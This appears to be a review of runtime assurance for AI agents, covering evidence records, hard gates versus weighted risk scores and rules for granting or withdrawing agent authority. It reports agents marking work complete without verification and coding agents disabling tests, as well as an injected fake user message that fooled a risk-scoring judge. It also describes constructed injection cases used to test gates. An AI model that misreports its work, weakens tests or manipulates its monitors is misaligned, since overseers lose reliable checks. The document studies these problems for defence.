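### From the state of the system to a supported claim

Shajari's chain from the situation to the agent's authority runs as follows:

1. The system maintains a description of the current state. It covers the agent and its configuration, the services it depends on, outside conditions such as the market, the people who supervise or approve, and recent behaviour as reconstructed from logs.
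2. It checks each piece of evidence against this state and keeps the eligible ones.
3. It works out which claims the eligible evidence supports, for example "this model is reliable enough for live trading". One eligible report may not be enough, because a claim can require several kinds of evidence. A claim can be supported, degraded or unassured.
4. A policy determines what the agent may do, given the supported claims and the owner's ceiling.

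Suppose evaluation report 17 covers model $M_1$, and the company replaces that model with $M_2$. The report still describes $M_1$'s performance correctly, but it is no longer eligible, so the claim about the model loses its support unless other evidence covers $M_2$. The same can happen without any decision by the company if an agent rewrites its own memory, prompts or skills, because the tests examined the agent before those changes.

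Shajari tested the chain on a trading program with a simulated broker. He kept the model, prompt, tools and credentials fixed and switched the market from the normal conditions covered by the evidence to new ones, then back. The evidence remained valid throughout but didn't apply to the new conditions. The claim that autonomous trading was safe went from supported to unassured, and the agent's limits tightened until the old conditions returned. In another test, he changed the dashboard's colour theme, and no claim changed. The tests show that the program follows its declared rules, but not that software can recognise an unfamiliar market, since the experiment supplied the market's label.

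To avoid rechecking everything after each change, the system uses a graph of declared dependencies, such as "report 23 assumes volatility below a certain level". If nobody has declared that a report depends on the accuracy of a data feed, a fault in the feed will not trigger a new check of the report. Shajari leaves finding undeclared dependencies to future research.

### The evidence record

Someone who investigates a payment months later needs to know what evidence the gate had at the time. The Runtime Assurance Contract requires a record of every transition, whether the system pays, retries, asks for a review or stops. Zabolotnii lists these fields:

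| Field | What someone can check later |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Which transition a complaint or another record refers to |
| Time | Whether the evidence was fresh at that moment |
| Source | Where the record came from, and whether that source was acceptable |
| State before and state after | Whether the rules permitted this move |
| Transition | Whether the system acted, retried, deferred or did something else |
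| Context version | Which data the agent was working from |
| Rule version | Whether the limit was still 50,000 euros or already 40,000 |
| Component version | Which model or tool did the step, and whether it was eligible |
| Gate outcomes | Which checks passed, failed or gave no answer |
| Remaining retry budget | Whether the agent had any attempts left |
| Input hash | Whether a document produced later is the one the system used |
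| Output reference | What the component produced |
| Reason | Why the system chose this transition |
| Review required | Whether a person had to look at the action |
| Reviewer | Who that person was |
| Review outcome | Whether the review was pending, approved, rejected, timed out or returned for changes |

An empty reviewer field means that no reviewer is available or assigned yet, and the system must not treat it as approval. The input hash is a fingerprint, like the one used for policy binding, that identifies an invoice without storing a copy of it in the record.

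The record also needs the obligations. Wu and colleagues point out that a list of the evidence alone does not show whether the system considered everything it should have. A file with a ledger snapshot and two approvals may look complete to a reader who doesn't know that the policy also required a check of the recipient.

Apart from any legal duty to keep logs, two reasons support the contract's rule that a missing record is an operational failure. First, later decisions depend on earlier records. If the morning's payment of 18,000 euros left no record, the running total for the day is too low and the same invoice can go through again. Second, a payment that passed through the gate but left no record looks exactly like one that bypassed it. An employee who fills in the record a week later can write down what should have happened, but cannot recover what the gate received. In one of Zabolotnii's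 illustrations, an agent drafts a recommendation for a court, and its risk score is low enough to pass. However, one field on the origin of the evidence is missing, so the system must not release the draft until it has verified that origin.

Records can also be altered. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, describe a log for coding agents in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous one:

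$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry and $\|$ joins the two pieces of data. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. This reveals the tampering unless the intruder can recompute the whole chain and replace every copy of the last fingerprint. The chain cannot detect an event that was never logged or an entry that was false when written.

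Keeping full logs is risky too. In the raw logs of 45 coding sessions, Khan and Kumar K S found 1,326 records with strings that looked like passwords or access keys. Their own log, which leaves out prompts, messages and file contents, took up a fifth of the space and contained none of those strings.

### False, contradictory, self-written and absent evidence

Suppose a thief posing as a supplier sends an invoice with a new bank account and telephone number. An employee calls that number, and the thief confirms the account. The call took place, the employee was authorized to make it, and the record is complete and two hours old. If the obligation requires only a call to a number given for the supplier, its state is valid and the company pays the thief. Requiring a call to the number in the original contract would stop this fraud, but not one in which the thief has taken over the supplier's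 telephone line.

Test results can mislead in a similar way. Shajari concedes that if an agent can tell an evaluation from real work, the evidence can be authentic, current and obtained under the right conditions, yet still overstate how well the agent behaves in operation. He suggests adding representativeness as a condition, but his scheme does not model it.

When two sources disagree, the company needs a rule that an attacker cannot exploit. If the most recent source wins, a thief can redirect a payment by sending the latest message. If every source must agree, anyone can hold up payments by emailing a different account number. The list of admissible sources helps with both problems. An email from an unknown sender isn't admissible, so it creates no formal conflict, although a sensible company would still have someone look at it. A letter from the supplier's known address is admissible,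 so if it gives a different account number, the payment has to wait until someone has explained the difference.

An agent's own statements are tempting to use as evidence because they are always available, but the payment agent can write "bank details confirmed" in its notes whether or not anyone made a call. Khan and Kumar K S treat such statements as claims that need independent proof, and measured how often coding agents left them unproved. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without independent verification after the last edit, with a confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The exact share is uncertain because the raw rate ranged from 25.1% to 42.1% across four versions of the program that classified the episodes. Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, and 186 of these had no verification between the edit and the mark. The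 work may have been fine, but the logs contain only the agent's claim that it was.

This does not rule out all evidence that an agent helps produce. Shajari would accept records of its performance in simulations or protected logs, provided the agent cannot decide by itself that they are good enough. A test run recorded by the surrounding program is better evidence than the agent's statement that "all tests pass". But the recorded run proves little if the agent has edited the tests, and Zabolotnii's cases include several ways a coding agent can disable them.

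The absence of a warning can be mistaken for evidence that an action is safe. Suppose the company requires that its fraud service has issued no warning about a supplier. If the service crashes, it issues no warnings, and a check that only tests for warnings will pass. The obligation should instead require a positive report, such as "no warning on file", from the last five minutes. A crash then leaves the obligation expired or unknown, and the payment waits.

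The same mistake can occur when a program treats a request as a result. In Khan and Kumar K S's sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested file changes never succeeded, but a log of requests alone would show them all as made. Their system lists a change as "proposed" until a matching completion arrives. Changes in the agent's surroundings may have no request to match. Shajari's system, for example, can respond to a market crash only once a monitor reports it. If the monitor fails to do so, the system continues to rely on evidence from calmer days.

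### Verdicts from language-model judges

Some obligations require judgement. Checking whether an invoice describes work the company ordered requires comparing it with a contract and perhaps a long exchange of emails. A fixed rule cannot do this, but a language model can attempt it.

Zabolotnii treats the model's verdict as evidence that can justify referring a payment to a reviewer or reducing the agent's autonomy, but cannot grant permission. One reason is that an attacker may be able to write part of what the model reads. He cites a research deployment in which a language model scored each tool call for risk, and any call scoring at least 3 out of 10 waited for a human decision. When the researchers inserted a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the score was below 3, so the action would have gone ahead without a human decision.

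Shajari also treats such verdicts as evidence, but his scheme lets a policy accept them in support of a claim. He describes a record that would identify the judge and its version, the exact action it assessed, the estimated risk and uncertainty, and how long the assessment remains valid. A favourable verdict on one invoice could then not be used as evidence for another. His prototype does not implement this.

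The best argument for letting model judges authorize actions is that they may be more accurate than rules. He and Yu's panel of models caught far more unsafe changes than their fixed rules did, so a company that always gives the rule the final say may be relying on the worse check. Denying judges this authority can also make no difference in practice. When every other obligation is valid and only the verdict "this matches the contract" is outstanding, that verdict releases the payment, even if the company doesn't call it permission.

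The second objection is right about such cases. A company that lets a model's verdict satisfy an obligation should acknowledge that it has given the model part of the decision. Treating the verdict as evidence still limits the effect of a mistake, because a model that is wrong about the contract cannot make an expired confirmation valid or raise the 50,000-euro limit. For payments where a wrong verdict would be too costly, the obligation can also require a person's judgement.

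Agreement between judges may be weaker evidence than it seems. For one experiment, Zabolotnii had two separate sessions of the same model label 72 proposed actions as allowed, in need of review or blocked, and they agreed on all 72. He warns that judges from one model family applying the same written policy can make the same errors, so their agreement does not make them an independent authority on the right answer.

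### Confidence, trust scores and assurance cases

A model's confidence describes its own answer. The payment agent has paid the same account twenty times and might be 99% confident that the account is correct. That estimate may be good, but the obligation remains expired because nobody has called the supplier since yesterday. Shajari accepts uncertainty estimates as one kind of evidence, but notes that good average performance does not establish reliability in a particular case.

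A trust score condenses an agent's record into a single number. Five thousand correct payments may give the payment agent a high score, which is evidence about the agent but doesn't show whether this supplier has changed banks. Nor does a single number show which tasks the agent does well. Shajari prefers separate claims, because a trading agent may have earned the right to make small trades in widely traded shares without having shown that it can handle borrowed money.

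An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the payment agent, the main claim might be that it will not cause serious losses through misdirected payments. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support it, for example that a 24-hour limit catches most fraudulent changes of account. The argument can be sound even when this morning's confirmation is missing. Zabolotnii points out that an assurance case organises evidence into an argument and does not usually control what a running system does next.

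Calinescu and colleagues, whose work Zabolotnii cites, developed dynamic assurance cases for software that changes its own configuration. The system updates the evidence in these cases while it runs. This is closer to an evidence state, but the updated argument still concerns the whole system, whereas Zabolotnii wants current evidence to be a condition of each consequential action. Shajari's chain combines elements of both approaches by keeping a small set of claims up to date and making the agent's authority depend on them.

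A company needs the assurance case as well as the evidence states. The gate can check whether a confirmation is less than 24 hours old, but it takes an argument about fraud, suppliers and staff to justify choosing 24 hours instead of 12 or 48.

### The expired confirmation

The account for the 18,000-euro invoice is very probably still correct, even though its confirmation is 30 hours old. The evidence state means only that the company has gone longer without checking the account than it decided to accept. It is not a reason to accuse the supplier or to delete the account from the register.

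An employee therefore calls the supplier on the number in the contract. If the supplier confirms the account, the obligation becomes valid. If the supplier gives a different account, the evidence is conflicting, and the employee has to find out whether the supplier has changed banks. If nobody answers, the obligation remains expired.

The employee should make the call before the review. Under Wu and colleagues' profile, new evidence requires a new judgement of the whole payment, even if it only confirms the old evidence. Zabolotnii similarly ties an approval to the versions the reviewer examined, so a confirmation that arrives after the approval may force the reviewer to start again. The new confirmation can also expire before the review. If the employee calls at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the payment is still waiting for a reviewer at 9.30 a.m. on Wednesday, someone has to call again.

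## Hard gates and weighted risk scores

The invoice for 18,000 euros has to meet several conditions, including a recent confirmation of the bank details and a reviewer's approval. The gate checks each condition and then needs a rule for combining the results into one decision.

A conjunction releases the payment only if every mandatory check passes. A weighted sum assigns each result a risk score, adds the scores, and releases the payment if the total stays below a threshold. The expired confirmation blocks the payment by itself under the conjunction, but only raises the total under the weighted sum, so the payment can still go out if the other scores are low enough.

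### The two rules

In the Runtime Assurance Contract, Zabolotnii writes the conjunction as

$$\text{Permit} = [\delta_t = \text{act}] \land \bigwedge_{g \in \mathcal{G}_t} [g = 1]$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the move selected by the contract's transition policy, and $\mathcal{G}_t$ is the set of mandatory gates that apply to the action. A gate that fails (0) or returns no result ($\bot$) blocks the action. Even if every gate passes, the action does not proceed if the transition policy has selected waiting or asking for a review.

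The contract has a minimum of six gates, which require that:

- the action is within the agent's autonomy boundary, or a required review has approved it;
- the information behind it is fresh and traceable;
- the evidence record is complete and comes from a valid source;
- the model or tool is eligible for the task;
- a required reviewer is available in time;
- no earlier failure on the way to this action remains unresolved.

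The weighted sum permits an action if

$$\sum_i w_i m_i < \tau$$

where $m_i$ measures risk signal $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $w_i$ is its weight and $\tau$ is the threshold. A higher total means more risk.

Decision researchers call a rule compensatory if a good value on one attribute can make up for a bad value on another. The weighted sum is compensatory because a signal of zero adds nothing to the total, which leaves room below the threshold for some other risk.

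### From human choices to safety conditions

The distinction comes from research on how people judge and choose. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) reports that earlier studies had found that linear models, which add up weighted attributes, approximated human judgement well in many situations. In 1970, Einhorn offered an alternative, the conjunctive model, in which each attribute has its own cut-off.

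Two years later Tversky described "elimination by aspects", in which people discard alternatives one attribute at a time, starting with the most important, until one remains. *Elimination by aspects*, an entry on a behavioural economics website, gives the example of a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by distance from the beach, and then by guest reviews. A two-star hotel on the beach with excellent reviews drops out at the first step. A gate is closer to Einhorn's model because it judges a single action instead of choosing among alternatives.

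A traveller who refuses to let a good location make up for a hotel's missing star may miss a bargain. But Zabolotnii argues that if safety conditions can compensate for each other, meeting one becomes permission to violate another. For example, an agent should not send money to an unconfirmed account just because the invoice amount is correct.

A company might try to learn its weights from its reviewers' past decisions. *Probabilistic subset conjunction* examines rules that accept an alternative if it meets a minimum number of criteria, including the conjunction, which requires all of them. It reports that if people make errors in applying such a rule, a logistic regression, a statistical model built on a weighted sum, can fit their decisions well and still misrepresent how they made them. The company's score could therefore reproduce nearly all past decisions and still release a payment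 that every reviewer would have stopped.

### A signal of 0.85 that passes

Zabolotnii found a weighted sum of this kind in the documentation of TypeSafe, a vendor of software that evaluates messages. Its introductory example quarantines a message when the weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. The weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Suppose the software puts the probability that a message is asking for someone's credentials at 0.85, and sees no other risk:

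$$0.45 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.3825$$

The message passes. Its score is too low even for the band below 0.6 in which the example calls for a review.

Even with a probability of 1, the credential request would score only 0.45. With these numbers, no single signal can trigger a quarantine, and neither can the two lighter signals together, since their weights add up to 0.55. At its original probability, the credential request would need about 0.22 from another signal to reach 0.6. That requires a probability of 0.73 for the signal with weight 0.30, or 0.87 for the one with weight 0.25.

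The same vendor's guide to guardrails for language models describes a design that sets a separate threshold for each hazard and can block a serious hazard even when its probability is borderline. But a developer who copies the vendor's introductory example gets the other design, which lets the credential request through.

Some systems add up yes-or-no results instead of probabilities. *Typology Processing*, the documentation of a transaction-monitoring system, describes a score that adds a fixed number for each rule that is true. Zabolotnii proves exactly when a weighted sum and a conjunction agree for yes-or-no signals.

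### When a weighted sum is a conjunction

His proposition has four premises:

1. All the weights and the threshold are positive.
2. Each signal is either 0 or 1.
3. Both rules use the same detectors, so the conjunction refuses a case exactly when at least one signal is 1.
4. For each signal, the set of cases contains one in which only that signal is 1.

Then the two rules make the same decision on every case if and only if

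$$0 < \tau \leq \min_i w_i$$

**Proof.** Suppose $\tau$ is at most the smallest weight. A case with no signal scores 0, which is below $\tau$, so both rules admit it. A case with at least one signal scores at least the smallest weight, and therefore at least $\tau$, so both rules refuse it.

Now suppose that $\tau$ is greater than some weight $w_j$. By the fourth premise, there is a case in which only signal $j$ is 1. It scores $w_j$, which is below $\tau$, so the weighted sum admits it. The conjunction refuses it, so the rules disagree. ∎

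In the vendor's example, the smallest weight is 0.25. With yes-or-no signals, any threshold up to 0.25 would turn the score into a conjunction, but the published threshold is 0.6.

The "only if" part depends on the fourth premise. Suppose the signal with weight 0.25 only ever appears together with the one weighted 0.45. The lowest score among the cases to refuse is then 0.30, and any threshold up to 0.30 produces agreement. Relying on this pattern to set a threshold above 0.25 is risky, because the first case in which the 0.25 signal appears alone will get through.

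The proposition also doesn't cover detectors that return no result. The conjunction blocks the action in that case, but the weighted sum can't be computed without a value for the missing result. Entering 1 for a crashed detector keeps the two rules' decisions the same, while entering 0 can make them differ.

### Why the dispute is about configuration

When $\tau \leq \min_i w_i$, a single signal is enough to refuse an action, and the absence of other risks cannot outweigh it. The weights no longer affect the decision, since one light signal leads to the same refusal as three heavy ones. The score is equivalent to a conjunction that allows an action only if every signal is absent. For yes-or-no signals, the case against scores is therefore that people may choose the wrong numbers or fail to keep them right.

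Such mistakes are easy to make. Suppose a company uses the weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 with a safe threshold of 0.25. It then adds a fourth signal with a weight of 0.20 and scales the others down to 0.36, 0.24 and 0.20 so that the weights still add up to 1. If nobody lowers the threshold, three of the four signals cannot stop an action alone, including two that could before the change. Adding a mandatory gate to a conjunction can never loosen it this way.

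A conjunction of gates removes the weights and the overall threshold from the decision, but engineers still have to choose the gates, test them and define when each applies. It also makes refusals easier to explain. Zabolotnii notes that a system using a conjunction can record which gate failed, while a total score does not show which condition caused the refusal. A scoring system could recover much of this advantage by logging every signal alongside the total.

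### A test with 174 constructed cases

Zabolotnii compared the rules on coding agents, for which the consequential action was writing to a file. He constructed 174 proposed changes, each using a different mechanism. Half were "injections", which contained a deliberate fault, and half were harmless controls matched to the seven classes of fault. The policy required the system to block 63 of the 87 injections, for example because they wrote outside the permitted area or contained a hidden secret. It required a person to review the other 24, which weakened the project's tests inside the permitted area.

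Each case went through three systems, which the study calls arms:

- The gate arm applied the conjunction.
- The score arm applied a weighted sum to three yes-or-no signals from the same detectors, covering the permitted area, secrets and tests.
- The protocol arm checked the file path as the agent had stated it and the form of the change. It did not work out where the path really led, and it did not read the content.

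Zabolotnii ran the score arm with the vendor's published numbers and again with the best setting he could find in hindsight. After the first run, he changed the detectors and repeated the test. Where the two runs differ, the table gives both results:

| Outcome | Gates | Score, published setting | Score, best setting | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, of 63 cases to block | 0 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
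| Admitted, of 24 cases to review | 7, then 0 | 24 | 7, then 0 | 24 |
| Wrongly refused, of 87 controls | 3, then 2 | 0 | 3, then 2 | 0 |

The published setting stopped only seven injections, all from the one class whose cases could trigger two signals at once, with a combined weight of $0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70$. The other 80 scored below 0.6, as the proposition implies for cases that trigger a single signal. The same leniency explains why the setting made no errors on the controls.

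At its best setting, the weighted sum made the same decision as the gates on every case in both runs. Those decisions included refusals of harmless changes, such as encoded text that the detector mistook for a secret. Zabolotnii tested 114 settings, combining each of the six possible orders of the three weights with 19 thresholds. Only the 30 settings with a threshold of 0.25 or lower, five for each order, matched the gates. That proportion depends on which settings he tested, so it does not estimate how often scores in real use are misconfigured.

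The change to the detectors between the runs limits what the zeros show. The first run showed that the detectors did not cover seven ways of weakening tests. Zabolotnii then added general rules rather than exceptions for those cases, but he measured the improvement on the same cases that had exposed the gaps. The second run therefore shows that the repair worked on those cases, but provides little evidence about new ones.

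The study also corrects an earlier version, which reported 280 cases. An internal review found that most were copies, with one template per class repeated twenty times and a single control line used for a whole class. Copies make a test look more thorough than it is, because a detector that catches one will catch them all. The first run on the smaller, more varied set exposed the seven gaps. Zabolotnii also reports that he first tested the score arm only at the published setting, which made weighted sums look worse in general. The wider search for settings overturned that conclusion.

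The gate arm implements the gates proposed in the author's own paper, so the test cannot establish that they are the right ones. The protocol arm's weak result does not apply to permission systems that resolve paths or inspect content. The code for the original gates is private, so outsiders can check the counts against a log but cannot repeat the experiment.

### 124 cases written independently

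Zabolotnii had written both the gates and the cases, so he had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write another set. Codex received the declared policy and a public description of three gates, but did not see the gates' code or the earlier cases and results. It wrote 79 injections and 45 harmless controls, and he froze the set before the first run.

The gates admitted 35 of the 79 injections and refused one of the 45 controls. The weighted sum at its best setting admitted the same cases. At the published setting, it admitted 78 of the 79 injections.

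Zabolotnii then examined the 35 admitted injections:

- Two got through because the test environment had not set up the files as the case described. With the files in place, the gates refused both.
- Eleven contained dummy credentials that the detector ignores by design.
- Six weakened a check inside a test, which the test detector does not claim to notice.
- The remaining 16 were faults of kinds that the detectors were supposed to catch. One involved a file path, seven involved credentials and eight prevented tests from running.

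Without the dummy credentials and the six weakened checks, 62 injections remain, and the gates admitted 16 of them (26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 38%). This figure covers only the faults the detectors are supposed to catch. A company that also wants to stop agents from weakening tests would have to count the six weakened checks, which raises the figure to 22 of 68, or about a third. Zabolotnii expects a separate check, which the experiment did not include, to deal with them.

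These misses would occur under either rule, because when no detector picks up a fault, every signal is 0 and both the conjunction and the weighted sum admit the action. Operators may now gain more from looking for missing detectors than from further argument about the rule, provided the score's threshold is lower than the published one. Both studies test decisions about one action at a time. Zabolotnii separately examined changes over the course of a task, using 18 traces and 24 synthetic episodes.

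### False refusals add up

The proposition assumes yes-or-no signals, but many real detectors produce noisy, continuous estimates. Each hard gate then needs its own cut-off, so a conjunction of such gates has several thresholds to configure instead of one.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter for chatbot prompts with a single cut-off, set at 0.50. Without the filter, a language model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts (73.2%) and refused 3 of 250 safe ones (1.2%). The filter reduced the number of harmful prompts answered to 17 (2.4%) but raised refusals of safe prompts to 27 (10.8%). Moving the cut-off would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

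In a conjunction, one mistaken gate is enough to refuse a good action. Suppose each of the contract's six gates wrongly refuses 2% of good actions, and their mistakes are independent. The share of good actions that at least one gate refuses is

$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 11.4\%$$

At that rate, a company that processes 200 legitimate invoices a day would wrongly block about 23 payments. To keep the total false refusal rate at 2%, each gate could wrongly block no more than about one good action in 300. If a task requires five consequential actions and each goes through all six gates, the chance of at least one false refusal rises to about 45%.

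Gates are rarely independent in practice. The total would be 2% if all six always made their mistakes on the same actions, and 12% if no two ever did. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks make the same errors, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, a set of fixed rules and four language-model judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and they both missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The fixed rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the rate expected from independent errors. A second judge may therefore add much less protection than its own accuracy suggests, while each false alarm it adds can still block a good action.

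The false alarm rate can also be unstable. A judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 6 of Yang's 379 harmless actions in one set of verdicts and 76 in another, which covered the same actions under different test conditions. A company that planned for a 2% false alarm rate per gate could get 20% from a single gate.

### What a sum does better

Separate gates can also miss danger when several weak signs point to the same problem. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. A new bank account is 20 times as common among fraudulent invoices as among honest ones, unusual wording is 5 times as common, and arrival just before a public holiday is 3 times as common. If the three signs are independent within each group, probability theory combines them by multiplying the odds of fraud:

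$$\frac{1}{999} \times 20 \times 5 \times 3 \approx 0.30$$

Odds of 0.30 equal a probability of about 23%. The new account alone gives only 2%, and each of the other signs gives 0.5% or less. A gate for each sign would either stop many legitimate invoices or let this one through. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a weighted sum, with weights that come from the data, is the correct rule for this kind of evidence.

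Compensation makes sense here because all three signs bear on whether the invoice is fraudulent. Familiar wording, for example, makes fraud less likely. But the 24-hour rule and the 50,000-euro limit are separate requirements, so meeting one gives no reason to waive the other.

A company can therefore use a weighted sum inside a single gate, such as the fraud gate, and still require every gate to pass. A high fraud score then blocks the payment or sends it for a check, but a low score does not make up for an expired confirmation. The Runtime Assurance Contract permits this use of scores. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, considers an agent's own confidence less useful for gating high-risk actions, because the agent would not have proposed an action it had assessed as wrong. AWS recommends independent signals such as anomaly detection and policy checks.

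The right threshold for the fraud gate depends on what happens after a refusal. If a refusal leads to a phone call that costs 20 euros in staff time and reliably exposes fraud, the call is worth making for an 18,000-euro invoice whenever the probability of fraud exceeds $20/18{,}000$, or about 0.11%. A new bank account alone, with a 2% probability of fraud, is reason enough to call. It would be a poor reason to reject the invoice outright, because 98 of every 100 suppliers rejected would be honest.

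## Transition rules: how authority shrinks, grows and returns

When a gate blocks a payment, the company still has to decide what happens next. An employee could renew the expired confirmation, a reviewer could take over, or the company could drop the payment. A transition rule determines the next state of the agent's task or authority, given the evidence. Some transitions affect only one payment, while others change what the agent may do from then on, such as when the company raises the agent's limit because of its good record.

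### Eight moves within a task

In the Runtime Assurance Contract, Zabolotnii writes the transition policy as a function:

$$\Pi(z_t, o_t, \eta_t) \rightarrow (\delta_t, z_{t+1}, \eta_{t+1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the state of the task, including the versions of the data and rules in use, $o_t$ is the latest output, and $\eta_t$ is the evidence. The function returns the next move $\delta_t$ together with the new state and evidence. There are eight possible moves:

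| Move | Meaning | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | An eligible component carries out a step | A model reads the invoice and fills in the payment call |
| Verify | The system updates the evidence | An employee calls the supplier |
| Retry | The same step runs again | The employee calls again after getting no answer |
| Switch | Another component takes over the step | A second model reads a scan that the first could not |
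| Escalate | The system asks for human authority | The payment goes to a reviewer |
| Defer | The task waits in a safe state | The payment stays in the queue until a reviewer is free |
| Act | The system releases the action | The bank receives the payment |
| Stop | This attempt ends | The company drops the payment |

Selecting "act" doesn't release the payment by itself, because every mandatory gate must also pass. When one fails, the contract restricts what can happen next:

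| What failed | Next move |
|---|---|
| The action is outside the agent's boundary, or lacks a required approval | Escalate, defer or stop |
| The information is out of date | Retry with fresh information |
| The evidence record is incomplete | Verify, and escalate if the policy marks the action as high-consequence |
| The component is not eligible for the task | Switch or stop |
| No qualified reviewer is available in time | Defer or stop |
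| An earlier failure is unresolved | Retry, escalate or stop |

In Zabolotnii's medical example, an agent is preparing a medication order from an outdated medication list. The system must fetch the list again, and even then it sends the order to a clinician instead of issuing it directly.

Each attempted action has a retry budget. Retrying or switching to another model uses up one attempt, and when none are left the system can only escalate, defer or stop. Switching doesn't renew the budget, because the budget belongs to the action, not the component.

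The budget matters because gates miss some faulty calls. Suppose a gate misses a quarter of them and its errors are independent. An agent that can submit five different faulty calls will get at least one through with probability $1 - 0.75^5$, or about 76%. With two attempts, the probability is about 44%.

Escalation doesn't clear a failure either. The reviewer has to resolve it, or take responsibility for going ahead under a recorded policy.

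### The invoice from start to finish

The invoice for 18,000 euros can now go through the whole process. Suppose the company allows two retries. Account A is the supplier's account in the register, last confirmed 30 hours ago.

| Time | What happens | Move | Bank details | Review | Retries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The model fills in a payment to account A, and the gate refuses it | Execute | Expired | Not requested | 2 |
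| 9:05 | An employee calls the supplier, but nobody answers | Verify | Expired | Not requested | 2 |
| 9:20 | The employee calls again, and the supplier confirms account A | Retry | Valid | Not requested | 1 |
| 9:25 | The payment goes to a reviewer | Escalate | Valid | Pending | 1 |
| 10:00 | The reviewer approves the payment to account A | – | Valid | Approved | 1 |
| 10:30 | The agent rereads the invoice and changes the payment to account B | Execute | Conflicting | Void | 1 |
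| 11:00 | The supplier explains by telephone that it is changing banks, and confirms account B | Verify | Valid | Not requested | 1 |
| 11:05 | The new payment goes to a reviewer | Escalate | Valid | Pending | 1 |
| 11:40 | The reviewer approves the payment to account B | – | Valid | Approved | 1 |
| 11:45 | Every gate passes, and the payment goes out | Act | Valid | Approved | 1 |

The approval at 10:00 covers only the versions that the reviewer examined, which is called version pinning. When the account number changes at 10:30, the approval lapses. It would also lapse if the company changed its payment rules or replaced the model that prepared the payment.

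If no reviewer had been available at 9:25, the payment would have waited. If the supplier had never heard of account B, the company would have stopped the payment and investigated possible fraud. A reviewer who leaves at 11:41 makes no difference, because the contract checks reviewer capacity when it requests a review, and a completed approval remains valid.

None of this changed the agent's standing authority. It could pay other suppliers all morning, because the expired confirmation affected only payments to this one. Other payments to account A would have failed the same check at 9:00, and the call at 9:20 would have allowed all of them to pass that check.

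### What it helps to remember

Zabolotnii used 18 hand-written traces to test whether a system needs to keep track of these earlier states. Each trace is a short history of updates, verification and sometimes a review, ending with a proposed action and the move that the contract requires. A program implementing the full contract chose the required move in all 18. Three simplified versions did worse:

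- A program that checked only the current gate results, without any memory of earlier versions, was right in 12.
- A program that continued to accept old verifications and approvals after the data or policy had changed was right in 13.
- A program that assumed a reviewer was always available was right in 16.

Since he wrote both the traces and the expected answers, the perfect score shows only that the program follows the contract. The other scores depend on the situations he chose.

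A later test compared the contract with ordinary software that also keeps state. The task was to decide whether a code change could be merged into a protected branch. The policy started from familiar branch-protection rules: required checks and reviews, approvals that lapse when the code changes, and a ban on reviewing one's own latest change. Zabolotnii added expiring reviews, limited reviewer capacity, deadlines and a retry budget, then implemented the policy twice, once with the contract and once as a separate program with the same features.

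After he froze both programs, a language model that had seen neither wrote 24 episodes containing 72 proposed merges. The two judging sessions described earlier classified 30 merges as allowed, 30 as needing review and 12 as blocked. Both programs matched all 72 labels. The contract had no advantage over the ordinary program, so a company whose existing software already tracks versions, reviews and retries may gain little from replacing it. None of the attempts ended in a deferral, so the test didn't cover what happens when a review is needed and nobody can do it.

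### Promotion and demotion

The agent's standing authority lets it make payments of up to 10,000 euros without review. Raising that limit would affect every later payment, so the company needs evidence about the agent's work in general.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) assigns authority separately for each skill. An agent first observes people at work, then produces drafts in a sandbox, where a person reviews each one. At the next tier, its output can take effect once a person approves it, and at the highest tier it works alone under monitoring. The payment agent might match invoices to orders by itself but still need approval for every payment.

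After the observation stage, promotion depends on the correction rate $\rho(W)$, the share of outputs in a window $W$ that a person had to correct. The agent moves up one tier if:

- its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- the rate is also below a fixed threshold;
- enough of its outputs pass a quality score, if the company has a validated one;
- a person has explicitly authorized the promotion.

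The agent is demoted automatically when the correction rate rises above a limit or when its uncertainty about unfamiliar material becomes too high. To regain the tier, it has to meet all the conditions again, including a new human authorization.

Taken literally, the first condition would hold back a perfect agent, because a correction rate of zero can't fall further. A company would need an exception for agents that are already good enough. Weber and Taneja's small pilot tested ways to restore the quality of an agent's answers, but not whether these rules promote and demote agents at the right time.

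Khan and Kumar K S propose levels for coding agents, each with its own evidence requirements:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | A log that separates requested edits from successful ones |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim of completion is verified or flagged |
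| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | At least 95% of completion claims are verified, and every handover is traceable to exact file versions |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code | Signed records of origin, independent tests of results, and automatic revocation if quality falls |

These levels are proposals, and current practice falls well short of the higher ones. More than half of the to-do items that the agents in the study completed after editing were unverified, whereas L3 would allow at most 5%. Khan and Kumar K S's prototype also can't yet support L2, because it detects that a test ran but not whether it passed, so it counts a failed test as proof.

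### Evidence from easy tasks

An agent can gain authority by doing easy work well and then use that authority on hard work. Suppose the payment agent handles 1,000 payments, 990 to familiar suppliers and 10 to new ones, and its only errors are on five of the payments to new suppliers. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, which would satisfy a 1% threshold, but its error rate with new suppliers is 50%.

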